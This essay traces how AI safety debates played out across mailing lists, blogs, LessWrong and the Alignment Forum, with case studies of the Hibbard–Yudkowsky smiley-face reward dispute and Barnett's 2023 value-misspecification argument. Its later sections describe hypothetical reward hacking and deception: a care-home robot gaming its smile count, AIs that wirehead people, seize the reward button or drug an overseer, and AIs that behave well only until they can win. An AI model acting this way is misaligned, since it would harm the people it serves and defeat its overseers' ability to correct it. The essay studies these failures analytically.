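# How discussion venues have shaped technical disagreement in AI safety

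## Where AI safety researchers have argued, and what each venue allows

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of the field works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be one person, an institution or all of humanity. Two researchers can therefore agree that alignment matters but have different entities in mind. The largest fears concern superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom earlier described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

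For most of the field's history, researchers had nothing resembling a superintelligence to experiment on, so they relied heavily on argument. Much of this argument took place outside academic journals, on mailing lists, blogs, forums, social media and chat servers. Each of these venues has its own rules on length, replies, moderation and who may take part.

Those rules could change how an argument goes. A limit of 280 characters leaves little room for definitions, and readers of a members-only forum may never see an outsider's objection. But the venues also drew different people, in different years, to different questions, so it is hard to tell how much effect the rules had.

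### Four questions to ask of a dispute

Saying that a debate went "well" or "badly" is too vague to compare one venue with another. Four narrower questions do better.

- Precision: did both sides mean the same thing by the claim, and could they tell if it were false? "AI will soon be good at law" fails this test, while "an AI will pass next July's bar exam in New York" passes it.
- Attribution: did each side describe the other's view correctly? If Ana writes that an off switch might fail, and Ben attacks her for saying that it will certainly fail, Ben has misattributed a claim to her.
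- Correction: did someone publish a fix for an error, and did the fix reach the people who saw the error? A blogger who misreads a graph and adds a footnote a month later has corrected the post, but most of its readers have already left.
- Resolution: did the dispute end in a proof, evidence, a settled bet or a stated change of mind? Two researchers who bet on that bar exam will have their answer by the autumn.

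Two people who still disagree can also partly resolve their dispute by working out which claim it depends on. AI safety researchers call this claim a crux, meaning that anyone who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question.

### From mailing lists to forums

The earliest of these venues were email lists. The Extropians list, which began in 1991, brought together people who hoped that technology would radically extend human life and abilities, and superhuman AI was one of many topics. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on the list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. From about 2001 he also ran his own list, SL4, for people who already took such ideas seriously. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel ran the AGI list, whose subscribers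 were more often trying to build general AI themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Yudkowsky wrote extensively for it, and his posts became the initial content of LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009 and was for years the main place for public argument about alignment.

LessWrong then declined sharply. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky turned most of his attention to fan fiction around 2013. Scott Alexander, another popular contributor, moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of its peak. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, habryka recalls that users eventually voted on whether to archive the site or rebuild it with him as head administrator. They chose to rebuild,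 and LessWrong 2.0 launched in late 2017 with new code and full-time staff.

Two more specialised sites appeared during the slump. MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum was for technical work on idealised models of agents. *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2014, while the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum* dates it to around 2015. Arbital, which Yudkowsky first pitched to its developers in 2014, was much more ambitious. Its makers wanted it to be a successor to Wikipedia that would host clear explanations of difficult subjects and improve online debate.

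In December 2016, alexei and Eric B proposed in *Arbital as single conversational locus* that Arbital fill the gap LessWrong had left. They agreed with Anna Salamon, who had recently argued that LessWrong's decline had fragmented important conversations and made it harder for the community to find the truth together. They thought Arbital could be the one place where everyone talked, with the discussion tied to a growing body of organised explanations. The project shut down in 2017, and its team wrote that they had tried both explanations and online debate and that neither had worked. For mathematics, they could not find enough people willing to spend the time writing good explanations. In February 2025, LessWrong's staff worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong, because the old site barely loaded any more.

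The Alignment Forum, a more modest attempt at a central venue, did better. It opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched fully on 29 October 2018, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum. The LessWrong team built it, and it shares its code and database with LessWrong.

Researchers were also arguing on general-purpose platforms. They had long posted papers to arXiv, a free archive of preprints (papers made public before or without peer review) that dates from 1991. Facebook and Twitter both opened to the public in 2006, and Twitter became X in 2023. Slack and Discord, which offer chat in semi-private groups, followed in 2014 and 2015. Substack, which combines a blog with an email newsletter, started in 2017. None of these displaced the forums. A dispute now often begins on one site and continues on two or three others.

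### How the venues differ

| Venue | Length limit | Replies | Who may post | Who moderates | Later edits | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians, SL4 and AGI lists | None in practice | Email threads, often quoting line by line | Subscribers | List owner and helpers | None: a sent email stands | Subscribers, and people who search the archives |
| Overcoming Bias | None in practice | Comments under each post | A few bloggers; anyone may comment | The blog's editors | Yes, for posts | General public |
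| LessWrong | None in practice | Nested comments with votes | Anyone, after review of a first post | Staff; established authors under their own posts | Yes | Public, with a core of regulars |
| Agent Foundations Forum (closed) | None in practice | Comments | Mainly members | MIRI | Yes | Specialists |
| Arbital (closed) | None in practice | Comments on wiki-style pages | Registered users | Arbital's team | Yes | Public, but few regulars |
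| Alignment Forum | None in practice | Nested comments from members, plus promoted ones | Members; others after review | LessWrong staff | Yes | Alignment researchers |
| Facebook | Very high for posts, lower for comments | Comments with shallow nesting | Account holders, within the author's settings | The post's author and the company | Yes, with a visible history | Friends and followers, or the public |
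| Twitter (X) | 140 characters to 2017, then 280; more for paying users since 2023 | Branching replies and quotations | Any account holder | The company; authors can hide replies | Only for paying users, briefly | Public, through a ranked feed |
| Discord and Slack | 2,000 characters a message on a free Discord account; more on Slack | Running chat, with optional threads | Members of the group | The group's administrators | Usually yes | Members, unless someone publishes the log |
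| arXiv | None in practice | None: a critic must write another paper | Authors with an endorsement or track record | Volunteer moderators | New versions; old ones stay public | Researchers and journalists |
| Substack | None in practice | Nested comments | The newsletter's owner; readers may comment | The owner | Yes on the web, never in emails already sent | Subscribers and the public |

The column on later edits matters because venues differ in which readers see a correction. An author on LessWrong can correct a false sentence in place, and everyone who arrives later reads the corrected version. Once an email to a list or a Substack newsletter has gone out, the false sentence stays in every recipient's inbox. A Twitter user without a subscription can only delete the post or add a second one, which people who saw the first may never see. On arXiv, anyone can compare a paper's versions, but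 a reader who saved the first version gets no notice of the second.

Moderation also takes a lot of labour. Before banning Said Achmiz, a long-standing and combative LessWrong commenter, habryka spent about a hundred hours almost every year, by his own estimate, trying to change how Achmiz commented. Few Facebook users would put that much work into moderating a thread under their own post.

### Karma and agreement votes

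LessWrong users vote on one another's posts and comments. The votes a user receives add up to their karma, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, an ordinary vote counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which the user casts by holding the button down, counts for 1 point from a newcomer, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. One strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma can therefore cancel the ordinary votes of ten new users.

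Supporters of weighted voting think that equal votes would let whoever arrived that day control every popular thread. Critics answer that weighted voting depends on the users with the heaviest votes restraining themselves. It may also disadvantage anyone who disputes a view that most regulars hold, because those users earned their heavier votes by pleasing the same regulars.

Partly to address that worry, LessWrong added a second vote to comments in 2022. Readers use the ordinary vote to show whether they want to see more comments of that kind. They use the agreement vote to show whether they think the content is right, and this vote doesn't affect the author's karma or the order of comments. A well-argued comment that most readers disagree with can therefore appear near the top of a page, with a high ordinary score and a negative agreement score.

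Users argued about this too. Some were relieved that they could reward an argument without endorsing it. Others pointed out that a total of minus nine might come from two people who disagree strongly or nine who disagree mildly, and that a comment making three claims still gets only one number. The objection most relevant to precision is that a button makes dissent too easy, because a reader who once had to write down what was wrong can now click and leave.

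### The members-only threshold

The AI Alignment Forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. Members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's work from LessWrong. Working professionally on alignment is not enough to join. Staff usually offer membership only after several existing members have become excited about someone's writing. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly. They get a decision within three days and, if rejected, at least a sentence of explanation. The forum still displayed these terms in November 2026.

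Everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone may reply, but a non-member's reply appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it. A researcher who reads only the Alignment Forum will therefore miss a non-member's correction, even a sound one, until someone promotes it.

The Alignment Forum's membership limits have affected authors as well as commenters. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) said he applied twice in 2020 and never heard back. He then co-wrote a post that appeared through his co-author's account, and could not answer the comments on it. Someone from the forum replied that the moderator he eventually reached had not wanted to decide alone, and that by going through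 personal contacts, the student had bypassed the usual process.

The staff defend the high bar by arguing that researchers should be able to trust that whatever they open will interest them, even if some good work stays out. In an early survey, staff asked 34 beta users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything). New theoretical research scored 4.4, and informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1. Informal discussion of "very core background questions about advanced AI systems", the questions on which the field's camps differ most, scored only 3.3, or about once a month.

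### Reviewing old posts

Most online arguments fade after a few days. Since late 2019 LessWrong has tried to counter this with an annual review, which its staff liken to peer review. Each winter users revisit posts from the previous calendar year, which are by then between one and two years old. They nominate posts by voting for about two weeks. A post with two positive votes goes on to a month of written reviews, and a post with at least one review goes on to a final vote.

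Each voter has 500 points, and the number a vote uses rises faster than its strength. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. A voter can therefore cast eleven votes at strength 9, or many more weak ones. Staff then weight each ballot by the voter's strong-vote power, so karma affects the result here too.

RobertM, who describes himself as one of the team's sceptics about the review, opened the latest completed round in December 2025. In *Are we full of bullshit?* he argued that a field without decisive experiments needs some way to check whether the posts that once excited people still make sense. He also hoped to spread corrections of ideas that had turned out wrong, "though that can be pretty hopeless".

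LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, from February 2026, reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Voters nominated 671 of them, 196 (about 4 percent of the year's posts) received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 made the final list. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. With so few posts reviewed, the process will most likely miss a mistake in an obscure one.

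The review does give critics a way to correct prominent posts. If a critical review earns 10 karma, a pointer to it appears beside the post wherever the site features that post as a winner. In the list of best posts, for example, a well-known post on AI control (methods for using AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy) appears with a critic's case against it attached. But the rules also discourage critics, because a post needs a review to reach the final vote, and a critic who writes the first one helps it qualify. One user proposed that negative reviews should not count towards this requirement. Another wanted an "anti-review" to find posts that readers had loved but that turned out to be false.

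### Text written by AI

Forum moderators now also have to decide whether a post's argument is the poster's own or a language model's. In March 2025, LessWrong allowed established users to draft posts with a language model if they added significant value, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and vouched for the result. Moderators enforced this policy fairly consistently for newcomers but, they later admitted, very inconsistently for everyone else.

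LessWrong's present rules date from early 2026 and are stricter. Authors must put AI output in a visibly distinct block labeled with the model's name. This includes model-written text that a person revised and a person's text that a model substantially revised. The rule exempts light editing, computer code, and facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help and then put into their own words. habryka roughly distinguished light editing, which changes a few scattered sentences, from rewriting several in a row. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing, and the site now automatically rejects posts that score high outside the blocks, whether the author is new or established. First-time posters may not use AI text at all. An autonomous AI agent may contribute only with a human who vouches for the result, with a narrow exception for an agent that has little-known information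 it believes would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

The moderators' reasoning bears on attribution, because a reader who asks an author "why are you so confident of this?" assumes that the author holds the view. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may reread it and find that they are not confident at all, in which case their opponent has been attacking a position that nobody held. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher who dictates his drafts and has a model tidy them, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his most popular posts. Moderators told him that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them at zero. This settled his case but left the rules' scope rather dependent on their judgement. The EA Forum (2026) has instead been testing automatic labels from a detector since July 2026, because its moderators found that some authors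 disclosed AI help needlessly while others understated it.

### What participants believe about venues

People who argue in these venues have firm but conflicting opinions about them. These opinions rest mostly on personal experience, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

Twitter receives the harshest criticism. Some LessWrong users advise alignment researchers to avoid it entirely, because they think its fast loop of social approval makes regular users' thinking as short, vague and reactive as tweets. Others think the damage comes from the back-and-forth, and that someone who writes elsewhere and only posts links is fairly safe.

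Two researchers who have argued on LessWrong preferred it to some other public venues but doubted that comments there change many minds. In the thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, complained of groupthink and of comment sections where people defend themselves and rarely change an important belief. He still rated the site above Twitter. A researcher who had argued against Turner in several of those exchanges thought LessWrong was among the least bad public options, but that only private conversation in person really works for such questions. He thought two people who have each spent years on a problem should not expect to change each other's minds with a few short comments.

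Turner had once found that persuasive and no longer did. He wrote that in 2022 he had dropped a picture of alignment he had spent four years building. The change took two weeks, mostly of written exchanges in the margins of shared documents. His account counts against the idea that text conveys too little to change minds, and fits the idea that the problem is having an audience, since a shared document has almost none.

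Some users complain that the Alignment Forum's bar for entry is so high that LessWrong is the real alignment forum and the official one is only a selection from it.

Another commenter in the same thread doubted that venues were to blame at all, and thought the old guard and the new guard talk past each other because the subject is extremely hard and the camps have polarised. Any claim about the effect of venues has to explain the disagreement better than this does. Two opponents who move from a public thread to a shared document should start to make progress if the audience is the problem, but should stay about as far apart as they were if the problem is the subject.

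## Would a superintelligence misread "make people happy"? Mailing lists to forum, 2001 to 2024

For more than twenty years, people have argued about whether a very powerful AI rewarded for making people happy would do so, or would do something horrible that merely counts as happiness. They have argued in a magazine column, on mailing lists, on a blog and on LessWrong, and Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in nearly every round. The question has stayed nearly the same throughout, which makes the effect of the venue easier to see than in most disputes, where the subject changes with the venue.

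### Smiles as a reward

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a proposal for making superintelligent machines safe. He distrusted rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought nobody could remove their ambiguities, so he wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would hard-wire the result into a far more intelligent machine, which would get a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they weren't. That machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness so that it could take this into account in its plans.

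Most computer scientists would describe these two kinds of training with terms that later caused trouble. They would call the training on faces supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and the training on rewards reinforcement learning, where a program tries things and does more of whatever is rewarded.

Yudkowsky attacked the idea on his SL4 list on 29 May 2003. He thought a machine rewarded for signs of happiness would eventually manufacture those signs, and he pictured "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

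The next day Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this described a reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, has a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of its actions. Such a mind would learn that happiness goes with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, much as a baby first loves its mother's warmth and milk and later develops far richer feelings about her. Hibbard added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice rewards him, but he has no wish to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

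The doll is a good example, but it could support either side. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound, so he doesn't want the doll. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine rewarded for the sound would come to care about the wife, though neither put it that way. Yudkowsky called the design "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe only by eliminating the intelligence.

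### Ten days on four lists

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Nick Bostrom was editing, and asked readers to report gross mistakes. One chapter quoted Hibbard's proposal, then described a US Army experiment with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The network seemed to have learned to find camouflaged tanks, but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky then asked whether Hibbard's AI would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

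On 5 June 2006, Hibbard sent *Re: Two draft papers* to SL4, the Extropians' chat list, the AGI list and the World Transhumanist Association's list. He complained that Yudkowsky was conflating Hibbard's idea with somebody else's failure, since he had never proposed networks like the Army's. He also argued that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than any person does, so a smiley couldn't fool it. Finally, he said he had revised the idea in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what counts as happiness, guided by people's agreement.

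Yudkowsky's reply of 6 June 2006 began by explaining that he had criticized Hibbard because of where Hibbard had published. The book's editors wanted him to quote named people, but most of those who had made the same mistake had made it in conversation or by email, and he thought it unfair to hold an email written in half an hour to the standard of a journal article.

Yudkowsky described that venue as a peer-reviewed AI journal. It was *Computer Graphics*, published by the graphics group of the computing society ACM, and Hibbard later called the piece a column, so it probably had no peer review. Neither man raised this in the emails. Two years later Yudkowsky cited peer review again, this time to argue that he was not attacking a straw man.

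He wrote that the tank story illustrated a general problem. A learner picks up a rule that fits its training examples but may not be the one its trainers intended. While the AI is young and weak, it never encounters a molecular smiley, so nobody can mark one wrong. By the time it can make them, the reward from a galaxy of smileys outweighs the frowns of any number of programmers. The AI won't review its goal and reject it as silly either, because the AI is nothing more than the code that contains the goal.

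On 7 June, Hibbard (2006) asked what kind of failure Yudkowsky was predicting, which was the most useful question in the exchange. Hibbard argued that if reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence, the machine will never control a galaxy. If it produces an intelligent machine that harms people, he would call that a failure of friendliness. He thought the smiley story was unfair because it assumed an AI that was generally intelligent but absurdly stupid at recognising people.

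If Yudkowsky meant friendliness, Hibbard wanted him to attack a strong version of the idea, and he listed six conditions for one. The AI would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any person, and keep relearning. It would count the dead as being as unhappy as possible, so that it had no motive to kill miserable people. It would use something like an average of people's happiness, so that it gained nothing by changing the number of people, and it would give extra weight to unhappiness. It would model what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another. Hibbard added that he no longer supported hard-wired recognition, the part Yudkowsky had quoted.

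Five days later Yudkowsky (2006) confirmed that he meant a failure of friendliness. He then distinguished two abilities he thought Hibbard was treating as one. Any AI can tell that a smile and a smiley are different pictures, since it only has to check whether the pixels match. Deciding whether both belong in the category "smile" is harder, because pictures don't come with labels.

In rough outline, his example has trainers label three photographs of smiles as positive and twelve of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative. "Smiling people" fits all fifteen examples, and so does "anything smile-shaped". When the mature AI first encounters a molecular smiley face, the two rules give different answers, and the AI can't determine from the new picture which rule its trainers wanted. More computing power doesn't help, because both rules already fit the training data.

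In his last reply, sent on 15 June, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree about categories well enough to understand one another, and that nearly everyone agrees a tiny smiley isn't a human. He said a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

The discussion should have turned next to the word "if." Yudkowsky had already said he thought a machine rewarded for human agreement would build tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard quoted that passage in full but answered only its last sentence, which happened to mention neural networks.

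### What line-by-line quoting did

Quoting made it hard for either man to misreport the other's words. Yudkowsky pasted in the disputed 2001 paragraph, so any subscriber could judge whether he had treated it fairly. He objected to Hibbard's phrase "recognize as accurately as any human" because it made the category sound like a property of the picture. Hibbard agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better.

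But the format also encouraged people to reply to every sentence, important or not. Hibbard's last message runs to about 27,000 characters, much of it text from earlier messages. In it he discusses whether Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* is really about reinforcement learning and whether brute intelligence can solve the problem of stupidity, but the example of the tiny speakers went unanswered.

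Hibbard didn't explain until that last message that by "supervised" he meant that an outside trainer supplies the rewards, which isn't the usual sense. He used "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include evolution and the scientific method. Yudkowsky meant something narrower, which he doubted could produce intelligence at all. A good journal referee might have made both men define their terms at the start, though either of them could also have asked the other in a one-line email.

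Posting to four lists brought in more readers, but they didn't all get the same argument. Hibbard's messages to the Extropians' list were bouncing, so he had to ask someone to forward one. A side discussion that came closer to the main point went only to SL4. Yudkowsky, who had warned that he was short of time, ended his second reply with "I do need to move on".

He did promise a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal and mentioning the 2004 revision, and the finished chapter has one. Readers can therefore find the rebuttal on the same page as the criticism.

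Hibbard's rebuttal, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), is much ruder than his emails. In it, he accuses Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". He also repeats the charge that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning with one type of neural network, although Yudkowsky had by then explained that he meant a general problem. Readers have to follow the links to the emails to find that explanation.

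### Knowing and caring

In the side discussion on SL4, Hibbard argued with another subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, who thought Hibbard's AI would find the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard's 2006 reply quoted the whole conversation, with his own original text now six quotation marks deep. He had pointed out that Powell obviously wouldn't do such a thing, and asked why an AI would if it understood happiness as well as Powell did.

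Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want." He wrote that the AI would care only about what made people happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is part of how they express emotion, so the AI would take it into account. He added that a desire for universal happiness probably amounts to sympathy. That assumes the reward would produce the desire, which was Powell's point.

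For example, suppose a care home buys a robot that earns one point for every smile its camera records.

| What the robot could do | Smiles recorded in a day | Would the residents approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring tea and talk to people | 40 | Yes |
| Play a video of smiling crowds to its own camera | 10,000 | No |

A dim robot might choose the video because it can't tell a screen from a person. A more intelligent robot won't make that mistake. But suppose the robot is brilliant. If a nurse asks whether the residents would approve of the video, it correctly says no. It still plays the video, because 10,000 is more than 40 and its reward doesn't depend on whether the residents approve.

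The obvious repair is to reward the robot only for things it says the residents would approve of. This might work very well. But the robot's answers might be wrong in strange situations that nobody thought to ask about, or it might find that the easiest way to earn points is to tamper with whatever produces the answers. Most of the argument since 2023 has been about how well such a repair would work.

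### A ban on SL4

Hibbard could argue at length with Yudkowsky on Yudkowsky's own list. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who also subscribed, fared worse in a dispute with Yudkowsky that August. In LessWrong comments in 2012, Loosemore alleged that Yudkowsky had responded to his technical objections with slander, taken his words out of context, and banned him after Loosemore offered to let an outside expert judge the dispute.

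The archive preserves some of Loosemore's side. By then the quarrel was about the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge "she is a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "she is a bank teller". On 25 August Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, wrote that Loosemore didn't know the research and wasn't even aware that the field existed. In a passage Yudkowsky quoted, Loosemore complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an argument he had never made, and listed psychologists he had discussed the subject with. The next day Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, began reposting his old messages to the list in at least nine numbered parts.

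These emails don't establish whether the ban was fair. One former subscriber thought Yudkowsky was basically right but the ban was still disproportionate. Loosemore later made much the same argument as Hibbard, that an AI confused enough to misread "maximize human pleasure" would never have become powerful. Hibbard's experience two months before the ban counts against the suspicion that SL4 was driving out that view. But Loosemore's main opponent was also the person who could ban him, and readers had no independent moderator to trust.

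### From the lists to a blog

In August 2008, Yudkowsky took the argument to the blog Overcoming Bias in a post titled *Magical Categories*. He quoted Hibbard's proposal and Hibbard's complaint about "such a poor implementation", linked to the emails, and told readers they had already seen the important parts.

In his blog post, Yudkowsky mentioned the 2004 revision near the end but left out Hibbard's rejection of hard-wiring, question about intelligence and friendliness, and argument from human consensus. He also used Hibbard as an example of how nobody has to pass a test before talking about AI morality. Most blog readers saw only what Yudkowsky had selected, whereas on the mailing lists Hibbard could restore a missing argument in his next message to the same subscribers.

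The post is also far clearer than the emails. In Yudkowsky's fuller version of the tank story, the researchers take 200 photographs, train the network on half of them, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. Then the Pentagon runs its own tests and gets results no better than chance. In the post, Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, though in 2006 both men had treated it as fact.

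He also gave the mathematics behind it. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A category sorts every possible image into "in" or "out", so there are 2 to the power of 2^65,536 possible categories. Each new labelled photograph halves the number of categories consistent with the data, which makes almost no difference to a number that size. What the AI learns therefore depends mostly on which rules it tends to try first, which researchers call its inductive bias.

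Yudkowsky concluded that the real problem was how programmers could communicate the boundaries of a category such as "good". No training data covers all the strange cases that a superintelligence could create, so he thought a solution had to "step outside the paradigm of induction on human-labeled training data".

Near the end, Yudkowsky also argued that the proposal would fail even if Hibbard managed to convey exactly what he means by a smile. The AI would please its programmers while it was weak, and later wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The mistake would be Hibbard's choice of smiles as the goal, since the AI would understand smiles correctly. Yudkowsky added in the comments that a superintelligence that never confused smiles with happiness would count against the proposal, because it would go on pursuing smiles.

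### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard gave up his proposal in September 2012, for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard 2012), he wrote that the AI would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and a 2011 conference paper by Daniel Dewey. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but now called it moot.

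Hibbard published a note with the word "error" in its title, which few people in these disputes have done. Academic publishing may not deserve all the credit. Powell's pleasure-centre objection had come close to the same point on the mailing list without changing Hibbard's mind, but the academic argument came six years later and was also better. Hutter's book describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, so an objection to it can't be answered by promising a better implementation.

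Yudkowsky had seen this in 2006. In his first reply to Hibbard, he wrote that he would have liked to use AIXI as his example, but that it needed too much space and most academics had trouble understanding it. He used smileys instead because of the limits of a general book chapter. Hibbard found the example so unfair that he spent much of the correspondence objecting to it.

### Barnett's question for MIRI

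By 2023 the public could talk to large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to moral questions and did what people meant when they asked for something. That October, Matthew Barnett asked in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) what this implied for MIRI's older arguments.

Barnett thought MIRI had considered two problems hard. The first was specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The second was getting an AI to care about maximising that function. He argued that GPT-4 had come close to providing the function, so MIRI's researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. He didn't claim anyone had solved the second problem.

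Barnett also distinguished such a function from an understanding of human values, since an AI might understand them perfectly and still be useless as a judge if it lied or stayed silent. But people could ask GPT-4 questions and read its answers. In the care-home example, he was claiming that engineers nearly had answers good enough to connect to the reward.

Much of Barnett's evidence came from talks and papers by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney scene in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. Barnett also thought people were misusing a MIRI slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care". As he read the original essay, the genie cares a great deal about the goal as written but not about what the wisher meant.

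Many readers nevertheless took him to mean that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand human values. He had already denied this in the post, so he added a note above the first line. If readers took away only one thing, he wrote, "please don't take away that".

Yudkowsky commented that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of, and that anyone who had concluded otherwise from close reading should "back up and start over". He said MIRI had always been talking about an AI's preferences, not its predictions. Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise, and quoted his own sentences to show it.

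Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a more substantial answer, arguing that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs because an AI that reasons badly about one subject will probably make mistakes about others. It doesn't correct bad preferences in the same way, since an AI that is indifferent to human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics. Another commenter objected that engineers can reward whatever behaviour they like, so training corrects preferences too. But an AI may behave well only because it has worked out what its trainers want to see, and training can't easily distinguish it from one that shares their goals.

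In one participant's attempt at a fair summary, Barnett thought GPT-4 could judge outcomes well enough to be useful, and Yudkowsky thought making the AI care was the hard part with or without such a judge. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. An opponent then pointed out that a program could already call a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thought this solved alignment. A defender of Barnett thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would lack context and think too slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself.

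Barnett also offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. But the bet would not have resolved the disagreement, because MIRI's side already expected powerful AIs to predict human judgements well.

### A note on a seventeen-year-old post

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), one of the essays at issue, describes a man in a wheelchair who wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes any outcome he can describe more likely. He tells it to increase his mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Ruling out one bad outcome still allows others. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

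In May 2024 he added a note at the top saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of their shortest complete description, and wasn't literally about an AI. That complexity matters for what engineers would have to make an AI want.

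Everyone who opens the essay now sees the note, but it doesn't name the people who were misrepresenting him. That October, Barnett wrote in the comments that he couldn't tell whether the note was about him, and he explained his thesis again in case it was.

Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect judge of outcomes wouldn't reduce the complexity of what has to go into the AI. Engineers would also have to physically connect the judge to the AI, he said, and if the judge were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett expected people to keep control of such a system, because checking an AI's work tends to be easier than doing it. He said his point was about what researchers now call outer alignment (specifying the right goal), and that he was leaving aside inner alignment (getting an AI to adopt that goal). Yudkowsky called the distinction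 "ahistorical and unYudkowskian", because other people had invented it years after he wrote the essay.

Barnett said he accepted the parable as written and disputed only the larger conclusions people had drawn from it. So the two agreed about what the essay literally showed, but they needed several long comments to find this out.

Two other commenters got further by asking what the complexity of human values was supposed to prove. It might make those values hard to describe to an AI, in which case GPT-4 is good news. Or it might make them unlikely to turn up by chance in an AI that nobody knows how to steer, in which case GPT-4's good answers matter much less. The second commenter replied that this argument barely needs complexity. If a goal takes *N* bits to specify, a random choice among strings of that length hits it about once in 2^*N* tries. Even a very simple goal of 20 bits would come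 up about once in a million tries, so if people can't steer what an AI wants, it would almost certainly miss simple values too.

### The readings against the texts

Yudkowsky's own emails contradict the claim that he once expected superintelligences to misunderstand people. In 2003 he described an AI that behaves well until it calculates that it can win, which requires it to know that people would object to its plans. In 2006 he told Hibbard that he meant a failure of friendliness, and agreed that a superintelligence could tell smileys from human smiles. Some of the best evidence was on Hibbard's website, and Yudkowsky has since wished that somebody had archived the old conversations in one place so that he could show people he had always separated prediction from preference.

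Barnett's actual thesis holds up better than MIRI's replies suggested. Most of "Magical Categories" is about how hard it is to convey the right category, and Yudkowsky wrote there that labelled training data couldn't do it. Language models learn from human writing and ratings, and they handle ordinary moral questions well, which is at least some evidence for Barnett's thesis. A MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky's also acknowledged, in a comment Barnett quoted, that the two of them hadn't expected AI to get so good at language so early.

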